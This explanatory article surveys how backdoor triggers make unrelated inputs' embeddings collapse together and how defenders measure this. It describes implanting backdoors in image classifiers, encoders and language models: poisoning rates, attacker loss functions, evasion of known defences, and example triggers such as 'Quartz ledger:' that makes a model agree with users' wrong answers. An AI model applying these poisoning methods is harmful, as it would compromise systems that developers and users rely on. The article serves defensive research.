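# Detecting backdoors from the way unrelated inputs collapse together in embedding space

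## Embeddings, backdoors and universal triggers

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately implanted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the network works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. In some backdoored networks, the trigger also causes collapse: it makes the embeddings of unrelated inputs, the vectors that the network computes to represent them, nearly the same. For example, the embeddings of a dog photograph and a lorry photograph are normally far apart, but they become nearly identical when the trigger is added to both photographs. Several methods of detecting backdoors look for this collapse.

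### How a network represents an input

An image enters a neural network as a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel, and each layer of the network turns the list it receives into a new one. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, one of the papers that started the current wave of research on backdoors, write the step as

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here aᵢ₋₁ is the previous layer's output vector, wᵢ and bᵢ are numbers that training adjusts, and φ is a fixed non-linear function. The vector at any layer can serve as an embedding, but the word usually means one near the end, because the final step of a classifier picks a label from the last layer's vector alone. An encoder is a network whose output is the embedding. Developers often download an encoder that somebody else trained on a very large dataset and train only a small classifier on top of it for their own task.

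A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector called a hidden state for each token at each layer. To get one vector for a whole text, a developer has to select or combine these hidden states. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025) lists three options, all at the final layer: average the hidden states of all tokens, use the last token's hidden state, or append a special end-of-sequence token and use its hidden state. *Training LLMs to be Better Text Embedders through Bidirectional Reconstruction* (2025) describes a widely used approach that relies on the end-of-sequence token, but in the comparison in *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings*, that option did consistently worse than the last ordinary token when the model had no further training. A single token's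 hidden state can represent a whole text because the model's attention layers carry information to it from the other tokens, as *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) points out. For the same reason, inserting one word can change the embedding of an entire document.

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

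sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling u to (6, 8) leaves the similarity at 0.96 because it depends only on direction. Replacing v with (−4, 3) lowers it to 0. Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1, which puts them all on a sphere. The squared distance between two embeddings is then 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the closer they are, the more similar they are.

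### Why similar inputs end up close together

Nothing in an untrained network ties position to meaning. Training on labelled data creates the tie directly, by pulling together inputs that share a label. Contrastive training does it without labels, and the standard example is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, built for images. They take a batch of N images and make two altered versions of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The two versions of one image form a positive pair; the other 2(N − 1) versions in the batch are the negatives. For a positive pair i and j the loss, which training tries to make small, is

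ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

The sum runs over every version k in the batch except i itself. The z's are vectors from a small extra network that sits on top of the encoder and is discarded after training. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.5 and there is only one negative. If the similarity is 0.9 for the positive pair and 0.1 for the negative, the loss is about 0.18. If the network gave every input the same vector, the loss would be log 2, about 0.69, or about 9 with a batch of 4,096 images. Contrastive training therefore discourages the network from giving unrelated inputs similar vectors, which is what a collapsing trigger makes it do.

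Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proved that as the number of negatives grows, minimizing this kind of loss amounts to making positive pairs coincide (alignment) and spreading all embeddings evenly over the sphere (uniformity).

Meeting both demands does not guarantee that embeddings reflect meaning, as Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025) show in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*. In their counterexample, all versions of one image share a single embedding, but the embeddings of different images are scattered at random. The loss is at its minimum, yet a classifier built on the embeddings does hardly better than guessing. They argue that contrastive training works in practice because altered versions of different images overlap. Crops of two different cars, for example, may both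 show little more than a tyre and so get similar embeddings. Each car's other crops have to stay near its tyre crop, which brings the two cars together. Cars with no similar crops can still be linked through a chain of other cars. Cropping that is too aggressive also creates overlaps between different classes, which makes the grouping worse. *Consistency of augmentation graph and network approximability in contrastive learning* (2025) notes that the theory of contrastive training is still incomplete, but for images this is a plausible account of why training without labels produces clusters that match human categories.

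Text encoders and image–text encoders are trained in the same way, but with other positive pairs. The text encoders in *Linear-Time and Constant-Memory Text Embeddings Based on Recurrent Language Models* (2026) start as language models, and contrastive fine-tuning then teaches them to tell relevant pairs of texts from irrelevant ones. Image–text training matches pictures with text of the same meaning. An ordinary chatbot is trained to generate text and has had no such contrastive training. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* compared the two kinds of model and found that token hidden states from a contrastively trained model can be compared by cosine, while those from a purely generative model largely cannot. A cosine of 0.9 between two hidden states of a chatbot may therefore mean much less than the same figure from a text encoder.

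### Backdoors and their triggers

Gu and colleagues built their simplest backdoors into a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of them in the bottom right corner, where clean images are always dark. They made poisoned samples by copying some of the training images, adding the trigger to the copies and giving them wrong labels, then trained the network on the originals and the copies together. In one experiment the wrong label was always the next digit up, so a 3 with the trigger was labeled as a 4. The trained network gave the intended wrong answer on more than 99% of digits with the trigger. Its average error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without poisoned samples. Measuring accuracy on a validation set would not have exposed the backdoor, because the set contains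 only clean images.

The same method worked on road signs. With a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, the network classified 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs fell by 0.7 percentage points. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

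A text trigger can be a single rare word. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used strings such as "cf" to make a film-review classifier label negative reviews positive. Inserting "cf" before "lifeless" in a sentence that complained of a "lifeless movie" raised the model's confidence that the review was positive from 0.10% to 100%. They chose rare strings because a common word like "the" would set off the backdoor in ordinary text, where users would notice, and would appear so often in any later training on clean text that the training would probably overwrite the backdoor. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes how later attackers used less visible triggers, such as sentence structure and writing style, and also targeted models that generate text. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes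 a generative model that answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with whatever the user suggested when the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the implanted behaviour appears. Researchers report it alongside clean accuracy, because a backdoor that ruins normal performance is easy to notice. The rate also needs a baseline from an untampered model, whose ordinary errors can look like successful attacks. Kurita and colleagues count only sentences from outside the target class, yet an untampered model still misclassified 4.2% of the negative sentences as positive after they inserted the trigger words.

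A universal trigger is one that works on inputs of nearly any content. The review Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, calls such triggers class-agnostic or input-agnostic and notes that most attacks and defences concern them. "cf" is universal in this sense, since it turns a negative review of any film into a positive one. The yellow square was meant for stop signs only, which makes it class-specific. The corner patch in the digit experiment is an awkward case: it works on all ten digits, but which wrong answer comes out still depends on the digit. Some attackers avoid a fixed trigger altogether. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, describe attacks in which a second network generates a different trigger for every image. For collapse the distinction is basic, because only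 a trigger that acts on unrelated inputs gives any reason to expect their embeddings to meet. (A pattern with similar powers can also exist in a model that nobody has tampered with, a natural backdoor.)

### What the attacker controls

Some attackers can only contribute training data. They might upload images to a public collection or publish web pages that a developer later scrapes. They choose the trigger and the poisoned samples, and the developer then trains the model honestly. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned samples keep labels that fit their content, so a person checking the dataset sees nothing wrong. Vassilev, in slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that poisoning about 0.001% of the data is enough to induce failures in generative models, which would be 10,000 documents in a collection of a billion.

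An attacker who controls training has far more freedom, because they can alter the loss or edit the weights by hand. This attacker may be a firm that trains models for customers, or anyone who publishes a model for download. Gu and colleagues edited the weights. They found groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20. After a user retrained the last layers on Swedish road signs, the edited model had 45.1% accuracy on triggered signs, compared with 61.6% without the edit. The edit also lowered accuracy on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%.

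Kurita and colleagues added a penalty to the loss whenever a training step towards the backdoor conflicted with the step that a victim's later fine-tuning would probably take. In one test, they poisoned a model using one set of film reviews and then fine-tuned it on another, as a victim would. The backdoor worked on 99.8% of triggered sentences with the penalty, compared with 14.5% with simple poisoning.

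The difference between the two attackers matters a lot for detection. When the attacker only contributes data, someone else trains the model, and the position of triggered inputs in embedding space is a by-product of that training. An attacker who controls training can aim for a particular position, and Gao and colleagues point out that such an attacker can always add a term to the loss for evading a known defence.

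### What the defender wants to know

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean three different jobs, and a method that suits one may be useless for another.

A developer who has just collected a training set wants to determine whether each sample is poisoned. The developer has all the samples and labels, and can train a network on them and compute every embedding. The developer doesn't know whether the data contains a trigger or what it would look like, but if there is one, it may appear in hundreds of samples.

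A defender who downloads a finished model and wants to know whether it is backdoored usually cannot see the training data. The defender may have the weights or only query access, and may also have some clean inputs and a reference model believed to be clean. In Khilar's setting, the auditor has the suspect model's weights, its base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that base, but no triggered inputs. The defender cannot observe any collapse without finding the trigger or something that acts like it. Guessing is hopeless because even a four-token trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" is one of roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences of that length in a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

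The operator of a running model wants to know whether an incoming input carries a trigger. During an attack, the input contains the trigger, but the operator has to decide before anyone acts on the model's output, often without other triggered inputs for comparison. Even if the operator judges one input clean, the model may still have a backdoor.

Three measures recur in the results for all these jobs. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that a detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned items that the detector flags). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned item higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

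These figures can look very different for the same detector. For example, if 500 of 50,000 training samples are poisoned, a detector that catches 450 of them with a false positive rate of 2% also flags 990 clean samples. Those clean samples are more than two thirds of everything it flags, and its F1 is only 0.46. When the items are whole models, there are often few to test, and 20 clean models are too few to distinguish a false positive rate of 1% from zero.

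## What collapse means and how to measure it

Collapse is a large rise in the similarity of unrelated inputs' embeddings when the same trigger is added to all of them. To measure it, take N inputs with varied content, add the trigger to each, and compute the embeddings z₁ to z_N. Scale each embedding to length 1, so that uᵢ = zᵢ/‖zᵢ‖. The average pairwise cosine similarity is then

S = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ·uⱼ

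Repeating the calculation on the same inputs without the trigger gives a baseline, S₀. The amount of collapse is the increase, S − S₀. The inputs must be varied because a thousand photographs of dogs would have a high S even without the trigger. For a language model, every embedding must also come from the same layer and token position.

### The average as the length of a mean

The double sum covers N² pairs, but nobody has to compute them one by one. A sum of dot products is the dot product of the sums:

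Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ·uⱼ = (Σᵢ uᵢ)·(Σⱼ uⱼ) = ‖Σᵢ uᵢ‖²

Dividing by N² gives

S = ‖ū‖², where ū = (1/N) Σᵢ uᵢ

The average similarity is therefore the squared length of the mean of the scaled embeddings. If they all point the same way, the mean has length 1 and S is 1. If they point in all directions, they cancel out and S is close to 0. For example, the earlier vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1. Their mean is (0.7, 0.7), whose squared length is 0.98. Their cosine similarity is 0.96, so the average over all four pairs is (1 + 1 + 0.96 + 0.96)/4, which is also 0.98. *Fast, Effective, and Self-Supervised* (2021), a paper on turning language models into text encoders, uses the length of the mean embedding itself as a measure.

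Two of those four pairs match an embedding with itself. These self-pairs always score 1, so they raise S when N is small. For example, ten embeddings at right angles to one another have an S of 0.1. Some papers leave self-pairs out, including *The Shape of Learning* (2023), which studies language-model embeddings. The average without them is (N·S − 1)/(N − 1), which is 0 for the ten embeddings. With a thousand inputs, the two versions differ by at most 0.001.

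### A worked example on CIFAR-10

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on 1,024 random images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It compared a clean encoder with a backdoored one, both trained on CIFAR-10. The attack trains the encoder to give any triggered image an embedding close to that of one chosen target image. The paper's default trigger for images of this size is a white square in the lower right corner, covering about a tenth of the picture.

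| | Without trigger | With trigger | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean encoder | 0.2193 | 0.2922 | 0.0729 |
| Backdoored encoder | 0.2442 | 0.9904 | 0.7462 |

In the backdoored encoder, the average similarity rises from that of two vectors about 76 degrees apart to that of two vectors about 8 degrees apart. The difference between the two rises is 0.7462 − 0.0729 = 0.6733. This difference is more informative than the final similarity of 0.9904 alone because it accounts for two factors unrelated to a backdoor.

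Some encoders give almost all inputs similar embeddings. *The False Resonance* (2026) reports similarity scores between 0.92 and 0.98 for random pairs of recordings in emotion2vec, an encoder for emotion in speech. A rule that flagged any average similarity above 0.9 would flag this encoder even without a trigger. Subtracting this baseline similarity removes the problem.

The other is that the inputs share the trigger. Adding the same white square to the corner of two photographs makes them more alike, and even the clean encoder's average similarity rises by 0.0729. An ordinary text prompt can have a larger effect. In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) put an instruction to classify the text in front of 100,000 sentences, and the length of the mean embedding in a widely used text encoder rose from 0.849 to 0.926. Squaring those lengths gives a rise in average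 similarity from 0.72 to 0.86, almost twice the rise in the clean image encoder. An instruction to retrieve relevant passages raised the average by only 0.02. The rise in a clean reference model shows how much similarity a particular trigger would add without a backdoor.

The rise is also limited as a measure because it can never exceed 1 − S₀. In an encoder with a baseline of 0.95, even total collapse would raise the average by only 0.05. Dividing the rise by 1 − S₀ gives the share of the possible rise that occurred. On CIFAR-10, that share is 98.7% for the backdoored encoder and 9.3% for the clean one.

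Very different arrangements can also give the same average. Suppose S is 0.5. The embeddings may all share one component that is as long as their individual parts. They may instead form two tight clusters of equal size at right angles to each other. Or 71% of the inputs may have exactly the same embedding while the rest stay unrelated, since 0.71² is about 0.5. A histogram of the pairwise similarities would distinguish these cases. Feng and colleagues mention a mild form of clustering around several points. When the attacker's target is a set of captions such as "a picture of truck" and "a nice photo of truck", triggered images are less concentrated than with a single target image. An S of 0.9904 is much less ambiguous, because nearly all the embeddings have to point in nearly the same direction.

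When the trigger is unknown, Feng and colleagues' detector, DECREE, searches for an input change that produces a high S.

### When a shared offset looks like collapse

A high S seems to mean that the encoder no longer distinguishes the inputs, but that does not follow. Take embeddings e₁ to e_N of length 1, all at right angles to one another, so that the inputs are as distinct as cosine similarity can register. Add to each of them the same vector v, of length a, which is at right angles to all of them. The dot product of any two new embeddings is a², because every other term is zero, and each new embedding has a squared length of 1 + a². The cosine similarity of every pair is therefore

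a² / (1 + a²)

This is 0.5 when a is 1, 0.9 when a is 3, and 0.99 when a is 10. An offset of length 10 is therefore almost total collapse by the definition above, but it loses no information. Subtracting the mean of the new embeddings removes v and leaves eᵢ − ē, where ē is the mean of the original embeddings. The distance between any two embeddings is the same as before the offset.

A shared offset about ten times as long as each image's individual part would produce Feng and colleagues' figure of 0.9904. So we cannot tell from this figure alone whether the backdoored encoder has discarded the content of triggered images or merely added a large offset to it.

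An attack can succeed without collapsing the embeddings. A linear classifier trained on clean embeddings scores each class k by the dot product wₖ·z, where z is the input's embedding. Adding an offset v to every embedding adds wₖ·v to the score of class k, regardless of the input. If v is long enough, the class with the largest wₖ·v gets the highest score for every input. The attack success rate is then 100%, even though each embedding keeps all the information it had before.

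Real encoders have shared offsets even without an attack. Ren and colleagues studied 38 text encoders and found that each one adds nearly the same vector to every sentence's embedding. The mean embedding's length ranged from 0.19 to 0.86, which for embeddings of length 1 means an average cosine similarity between 0.04 and 0.74. When they removed the component along the mean, classification clearly improved in 29 of the 38 models and clearly worsened in none. They had deliberately added models with long means, so the count overstates the benefit for a typical encoder. Still, the remaining components contained the information the classifiers needed.

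In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe something similar in backdoored language models. They plotted the principal components of embeddings at the ninth of 32 layers, with and without the trigger, for several kinds of trigger and attack. In each case the trigger moved inputs in roughly the same direction, so they approximate its effect as a single vector added to every embedding. If the trigger added exactly the same vector to every embedding, the differences between inputs would not change. The plots are weak evidence that the shift is this uniform, because they leave out most of the dimensions in which the differences could have shrunk.

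### Centring, then decoding

Subtracting the mean from the triggered embeddings and recomputing the average cosine doesn't show whether the embeddings still differ according to the content of the images. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves that if K vectors have equal lengths after centring, their average pairwise cosine, excluding self-pairs, is always −1/(K − 1). Centred vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero, and the dot products between different vectors have to cancel out the squared lengths. For 1,024 embeddings, the average would be about −0.001 whether the remainders reflected the content of the images or were pure noise. Abrahao used the result to withdraw claims from an earlier version of the paper.

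The size of the remainders is no better a guide. An offset of length 10 beside individual parts of length 1 gives the same directions as an offset of length 1 beside individual parts of length 0.1. Once an encoder scales its outputs to length 1, nobody can tell a large offset from shrunken content. Trying to recover the inputs' content from the remainders is a better test, because it checks whether the remainders still depend on that content.

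For CIFAR-10, a defender could centre and rescale the triggered embeddings, train a small classifier on half of them to predict each image's original class, and test it on the other half. Accuracy close to that achieved with clean embeddings would mean that the trigger had moved the embeddings by a shared offset, while accuracy near the chance level of 10% would suggest that class information had been lost. The classifier has to be trained on triggered embeddings, because one trained on clean embeddings may fail just because the trigger has moved the inputs. Low accuracy is weaker evidence than high accuracy, since a larger classifier or more data might have recovered the classes.

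*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) comes close to this test. It trains a decoder to reconstruct images from an encoder's embeddings and a few small patches of the original. If a triggered photograph of a cat has the embedding of an aeroplane, the decoder may produce a cat-coloured aeroplane or something meaningless, and the mismatch with the original reveals the trigger. This helps flag inputs, but it does not prove that the embedding has lost the cat's features. The decoder learns the normal relation between embeddings and images, so it would also produce the wrong image if the embedding still contained those features plus a large offset.

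There is some evidence that content survives a trigger in a language model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a nine-token Latin trigger that switches its output from English to French. Linear classifiers trained to recognise the language of a hidden state still labelled the triggered states as English through the middle and late layers, so the input's language remained readable even though the model was about to produce French. Language is a very coarse property, and the result does not show how much of the rest of the prompt survived.

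### Variance and distances between distributions

The simplest measure of collapse is average cosine similarity, S. A common alternative is within-group variance, the average squared distance of the embeddings from their mean. For embeddings of length 1, this variance equals 1 − S, so it adds no new information. On CIFAR-10, the trigger reduces the variance from 0.7558 to 0.0096 in the backdoored encoder, a factor of 79, and from 0.7807 to 0.7078 in the clean one.

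Variance is more useful when split into parts. Abrahao measures what share of the total variance in a language model's hidden states lies between categories of token and what share lies within them. For triggered images, the equivalent measure is the share of variance between the original classes. Adding the same offset to every embedding doesn't change this share, and neither does shrinking the rest of each embedding by the same factor. If the trigger had erased the class of each image, the share would fall to about the level expected from random labels, which is 9/1,023, or 0.9%, for ten classes and 1,024 images. The classes have to come from the dataset, not a clustering algorithm, because Abrahao found that clusters in random data with the same covariance as the model's embeddings, but no linguistic structure, looked almost as well separated as clusters in the real embeddings.

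Many papers on language models have used average cosine similarity to measure isotropy, meaning how evenly the variance of embeddings is spread over all dimensions. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) showed that it does not measure this, because moving a cloud of points so that its mean is at zero can take the average from near 1 to near 0 without changing the cloud's shape. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) repeats the criticism. Rudman and colleagues propose a replacement, also called IsoScore, which compares the variances along the cloud's principal axes and ignores the mean. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports both measures, using average cosine similarity for how distinct individual vectors are and IsoScore for how much of the space they fill.

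However, IsoScore cannot replace S as a measure of collapse, because it depends on the shape of a cloud of embeddings and not on its size. If a trigger squeezed a thousand embeddings into a tiny round cluster, they would score 1, or perfectly isotropic, just as a wide ball would. S responds when embeddings move to a common destination because it depends on their mean, which is also why it is a poor measure of isotropy.

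A distance between distributions compares the triggered embeddings as a group with the clean ones. The Wasserstein distance, for example, is the smallest average distance that the points of one group would have to move to reproduce the other. It rises when a trigger moves embeddings far from the clean ones, even if they don't collapse together. If every embedding moved by the same vector, the distance would equal the length of that vector, but the spread of the group would stay the same.

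### What is not collapse

The Wasserstein example shows separation, which people often confuse with collapse. Triggered and clean inputs are separate when they occupy different parts of embedding space, so that a clustering algorithm can tell them apart. Collapse concerns only how close triggered inputs are to one another. Hou and colleagues plotted the embeddings from several attacks on image encoders and judged that any clustering algorithm would find the triggered images from BadEncoder and CTRL, which stood clearly apart. DRUPE, a later attack, limits the distance between the distributions of triggered and clean embeddings, and its triggered images blend in with the target class. Yet if triggered images of cats, ships and lorries all end up among the aeroplanes, they should still become about as similar to one another as ordinary aeroplane images are. A detector that relies on separation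 would miss this collapse.

Measuring collapse means taking one embedding from each text and comparing only embeddings of different texts. Similarity among the tokens of a single text is a different quantity, although its formula can look identical. A language model may give all the tokens in one document similar hidden states while keeping two documents far apart. The average in *The Shape of Learning* can mix comparisons within a text with comparisons between texts.

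An output that is always the same does not prove collapse either. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes language models with several kinds of backdoors. One trigger makes the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" whatever the prompt, and another makes it answer in French. The first output has almost no entropy (it is almost fully predictable), but very different hidden states can all lead to the same most likely word. The French answers still depend on the prompt, so the model has to keep the prompt's content somewhere, although the hidden states may share a large offset. Collapse does not guarantee a predictable output, either. If the final hidden states were identical for every prompt, the model would assign the same next-token probabilities each time, but these could be spread over thousands of tokens.

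Some authors call the place where triggered embeddings gather an attractor. Feng and colleagues call it a dense area, and target region is a safer general name. In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches over time from a wide range of starting points, and to which it returns after a small disturbance. This requires applying a rule repeatedly, and different inputs may take many steps to become similar. If the rule is to halve a number, every starting number approaches 0, but after one step 8 and 6 have only become 4 and 3. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) studies attractors in this strict sense by encoding an input, decoding the result, and repeating the cycle. A backdoored image encoder computes each embedding in one pass, without feeding it back in, so it can give a thousand triggered images nearly the same embedding without having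 an attractor.

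## Why a trigger draws unrelated inputs together

Collapse is easiest to explain when the attacker controls an encoder's training, because the attacker then trains the encoder to produce it. In a classifier, or when the attacker can only contribute data, collapse is a side effect and its causes are less certain.

### Training towards one embedding

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, study backdoors in text encoders and give the usual form of the attacker's loss. The attacker starts with a clean encoder f and trains a copy of it, f*. For a triggered input x′ and a target t that the attacker has chosen, the first term is

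L_backdoor = 1 − sim(f*(x′), f(t))

This is zero when the triggered input's embedding points in the same direction as the target's. The target may be a text or, if the encoder comes from image–text training, an image. For a clean input x, the second term is

L_clean = 1 − sim(f*(x), f(x))

This is zero when the copy leaves the direction of a clean input's embedding unchanged. The total loss is L_backdoor + λ·L_clean, where λ sets how much weight normal behaviour gets. (Wang and colleagues print the second term without the "1 −", which would push clean embeddings away from their old positions, but their text describes the version above.)

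Collapse follows from the first term. Every triggered input has the same target, and embeddings that are all close to one vector are close to one another. The loss even sets a minimum for the average pairwise similarity S. Scale the triggered embeddings and the target to length 1, and let L be the average value of the first term. The triggered embeddings then have an average cosine similarity of 1 − L with the target. This average is also the dot product of their mean, ū, with the target, so it cannot exceed the length of ū. Since S is the squared length of ū,

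S ≥ (1 − L)²

as long as L is no more than 1. A loss of 0.05 guarantees an S of at least 0.90, and a loss of 0.005 guarantees 0.99, which is about what Feng and colleagues measured in their backdoored image encoder. The guarantee covers only the inputs on which the attacker computed the loss. But if those inputs are varied, the trigger is the only thing they have in common, so the encoder will probably respond to it in new inputs too.

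Without the second term, the easiest solution would be to give every input the target's embedding, with or without the trigger. The encoder would then be useless, and the victim would notice. The second term keeps the similarity of clean inputs near its old level, so similarity rises only when the trigger is present. Together, the two terms make the encoder extremely sensitive to the trigger. Adding a white square to the corner of a dog photograph changes only a small part of the picture, but it has to move the photograph's embedding all the way to the target's.

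The encoder can lower the loss either by erasing the content of triggered inputs or by adding a large shared offset in the target's direction. The loss applies only to the final embedding, so triggered inputs may remain far apart in earlier layers.

Some attacks set a looser target than one particular point in embedding space. *Beyond Native Success* (2026) describes a backdoor in the text encoder of CLIP, a widely used pair of image and text encoders. Training makes images of the target class match the triggered text better than they match competing captions, while a separate loss term keeps clean text embeddings near their original positions.

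### The attention account

The loss explains why the attacker gets similar embeddings, but not how the network produces them. Wang and colleagues propose an answer for text encoders, based on attention. At each attention step, the network computes an output for token i:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is token j's value vector, which is computed from its current hidden state, and the weights Mᵢⱼ add up to 1. If every token puts nearly all its weight on the trigger, every output is close to the trigger's value vector. For example, suppose each of the other tokens gives the trigger a weight of 0.9 and itself 0.1, and the value vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other. The outputs of any two of these tokens then have a cosine similarity of 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. If the weights were 0.5 and 0.5, the similarity would be 0.5.

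Wang and colleagues averaged the attention weights over all layers of the encoder. When they gave a clean encoder the prompt "zzzz a man with glasses", most of the attention went to the beginning-of-text token, which the encoder puts before every prompt. In an encoder with "zzzz" as its trigger, most of it went to "zzzz" instead. They found the same contrast between 375 clean and 375 triggered prompts. The tokens within a triggered prompt also had clearly more similar representations than those within a clean prompt, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. This held for CLIP and two related models, SigLIP and LongCLIP. Wang and colleagues call the effect feature assimilation, and their detector, AMDET, searches for it.

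The mechanism behind feature assimilation, which occurs within a single prompt, could also produce collapse across prompts. CLIP uses the final hidden state of the end-of-text token as the embedding of the whole prompt. If that token draws almost all its information from the trigger, its hidden state will be nearly the same in any prompt that contains the trigger. But Wang and colleagues measured similarity only within prompts.

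Concentrated attention does not fully explain the effect, because clean prompts also concentrate their attention on one token, the beginning-of-text token, yet their tokens do not become as similar. Wang and colleagues' Proposition 1 accounts for this difference with further assumptions. Let ε be the attention on all other tokens divided by the attention on the dominant one. The proposition assumes that ε is much less than 1 in both kinds of prompt and smaller in triggered prompts. It also assumes that the squared lengths of the other tokens' value vectors are about 1/ε times the dominant token's in clean prompts, but about the same as the trigger's in triggered prompts. In clean prompts, the beginning-of-text token therefore gets most of the attention but contributes little because its value vector is short.

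Under these assumptions, dividing the squared length of each output's individual part by that of the shared part gives about ε in a clean prompt and ε² in a triggered one. If ε were 0.1 in both and the individual parts were at right angles, the cosine similarity between two outputs would be about 0.91 in the clean prompt and 0.99 in the triggered one.

Proposition 1 therefore assumes the shift in attention and does not show that backdoor training causes it. The proof also has a gap. A layer adds the attention output to the token's existing vector, and the proof covers this step with a lemma for cases where the output is comparatively small. In those cases, the layer barely changes how similar the tokens are. Small changes might build up over many layers, but the proof does not cover this.

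Wang and colleagues also followed these quantities during backdoor training. As the loss fell, token similarity rose, and attention moved from the beginning-of-text token to the trigger at almost the same time. They rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1, so their plot shows when the changes happened but not how large they were. They call the relationship "a strong correlation", and the evidence supports no more than that, because the falling loss could have driven both changes separately. A better test would be to force the attention in a backdoored encoder back to the beginning-of-text token and see whether token similarity and the attack success rate fall. *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows that correlation can mislead, because some internal features in a backdoored language model detected the trigger almost perfectly, but altering them had no useful effect on the backdoor.

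### Why the pressure is weaker in classifiers

An attacker who poisons a classifier's training data gives triggered images the target label. The loss depends only on the class scores, which the last layer computes from the embedding. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this objective does not constrain the embeddings themselves. Triggered inputs must be on the target's side of the decision boundary, but they can be anywhere on that side.

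Suppose a classifier has two classes and two-dimensional embeddings. The target class's score is the embedding's first coordinate, and the other class's score is the negative of that coordinate. Two triggered inputs with embeddings (5, 25) and (5, −25) each score 5 for the target class and −5 for the other, so the classifier assigns both the target label with a probability above 99.99%. The attack has succeeded and the loss is almost zero, but the embeddings point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.92.

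In real classifiers, embeddings can move in even more directions without changing the loss. ResNet-18, a common image network, has 512-dimensional embeddings, and on CIFAR-10 it chooses between ten classes. The loss depends only on the differences between the ten scores, and these depend on at most nine directions in embedding space, so at least 503 directions have no effect on the loss.

Other pressures still push triggered inputs together. Training on labels tends to group samples with the same label. If the poisoned samples come from many classes, only the trigger, not the rest of their content, predicts the target label. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) reports that an attacker can implant a universal backdoor even when all the poisoned images come from one class, and infers that the trigger mostly determines the embeddings of triggered images. The trigger dominated less when it was meant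 to work only on certain classes, which makes sense because the network then has to check an image's content as well as the trigger.

How much content a classifier discards also depends on the kind of trigger. In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several triggers, all with the same target label. They estimated the mutual information between images and their last-layer embeddings, which measures how much the embedding reveals about the image and is zero if the two are independent. When the trigger was a faint pattern blended over the whole picture, the mutual information for triggered images fell almost to zero and their embeddings formed a compact cluster. When the trigger was a small patch, as in Gu and colleagues' attack, the mutual information stayed above that of clean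 classes, and the triggered images split into sub-clusters, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the images' original content.

These results came from poisoning 10% of the images in each class. When only 1% were poisoned, the mutual information for a third kind of trigger, a slight warping of the image, also fell almost to zero. Some of the loss with the blended pattern may have occurred before the images reached the network, because the pattern obscures the picture. Still, the patch result shows that a classifier can send every triggered image to one label without discarding what the images show.

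### Supervised and contrastive backdoors

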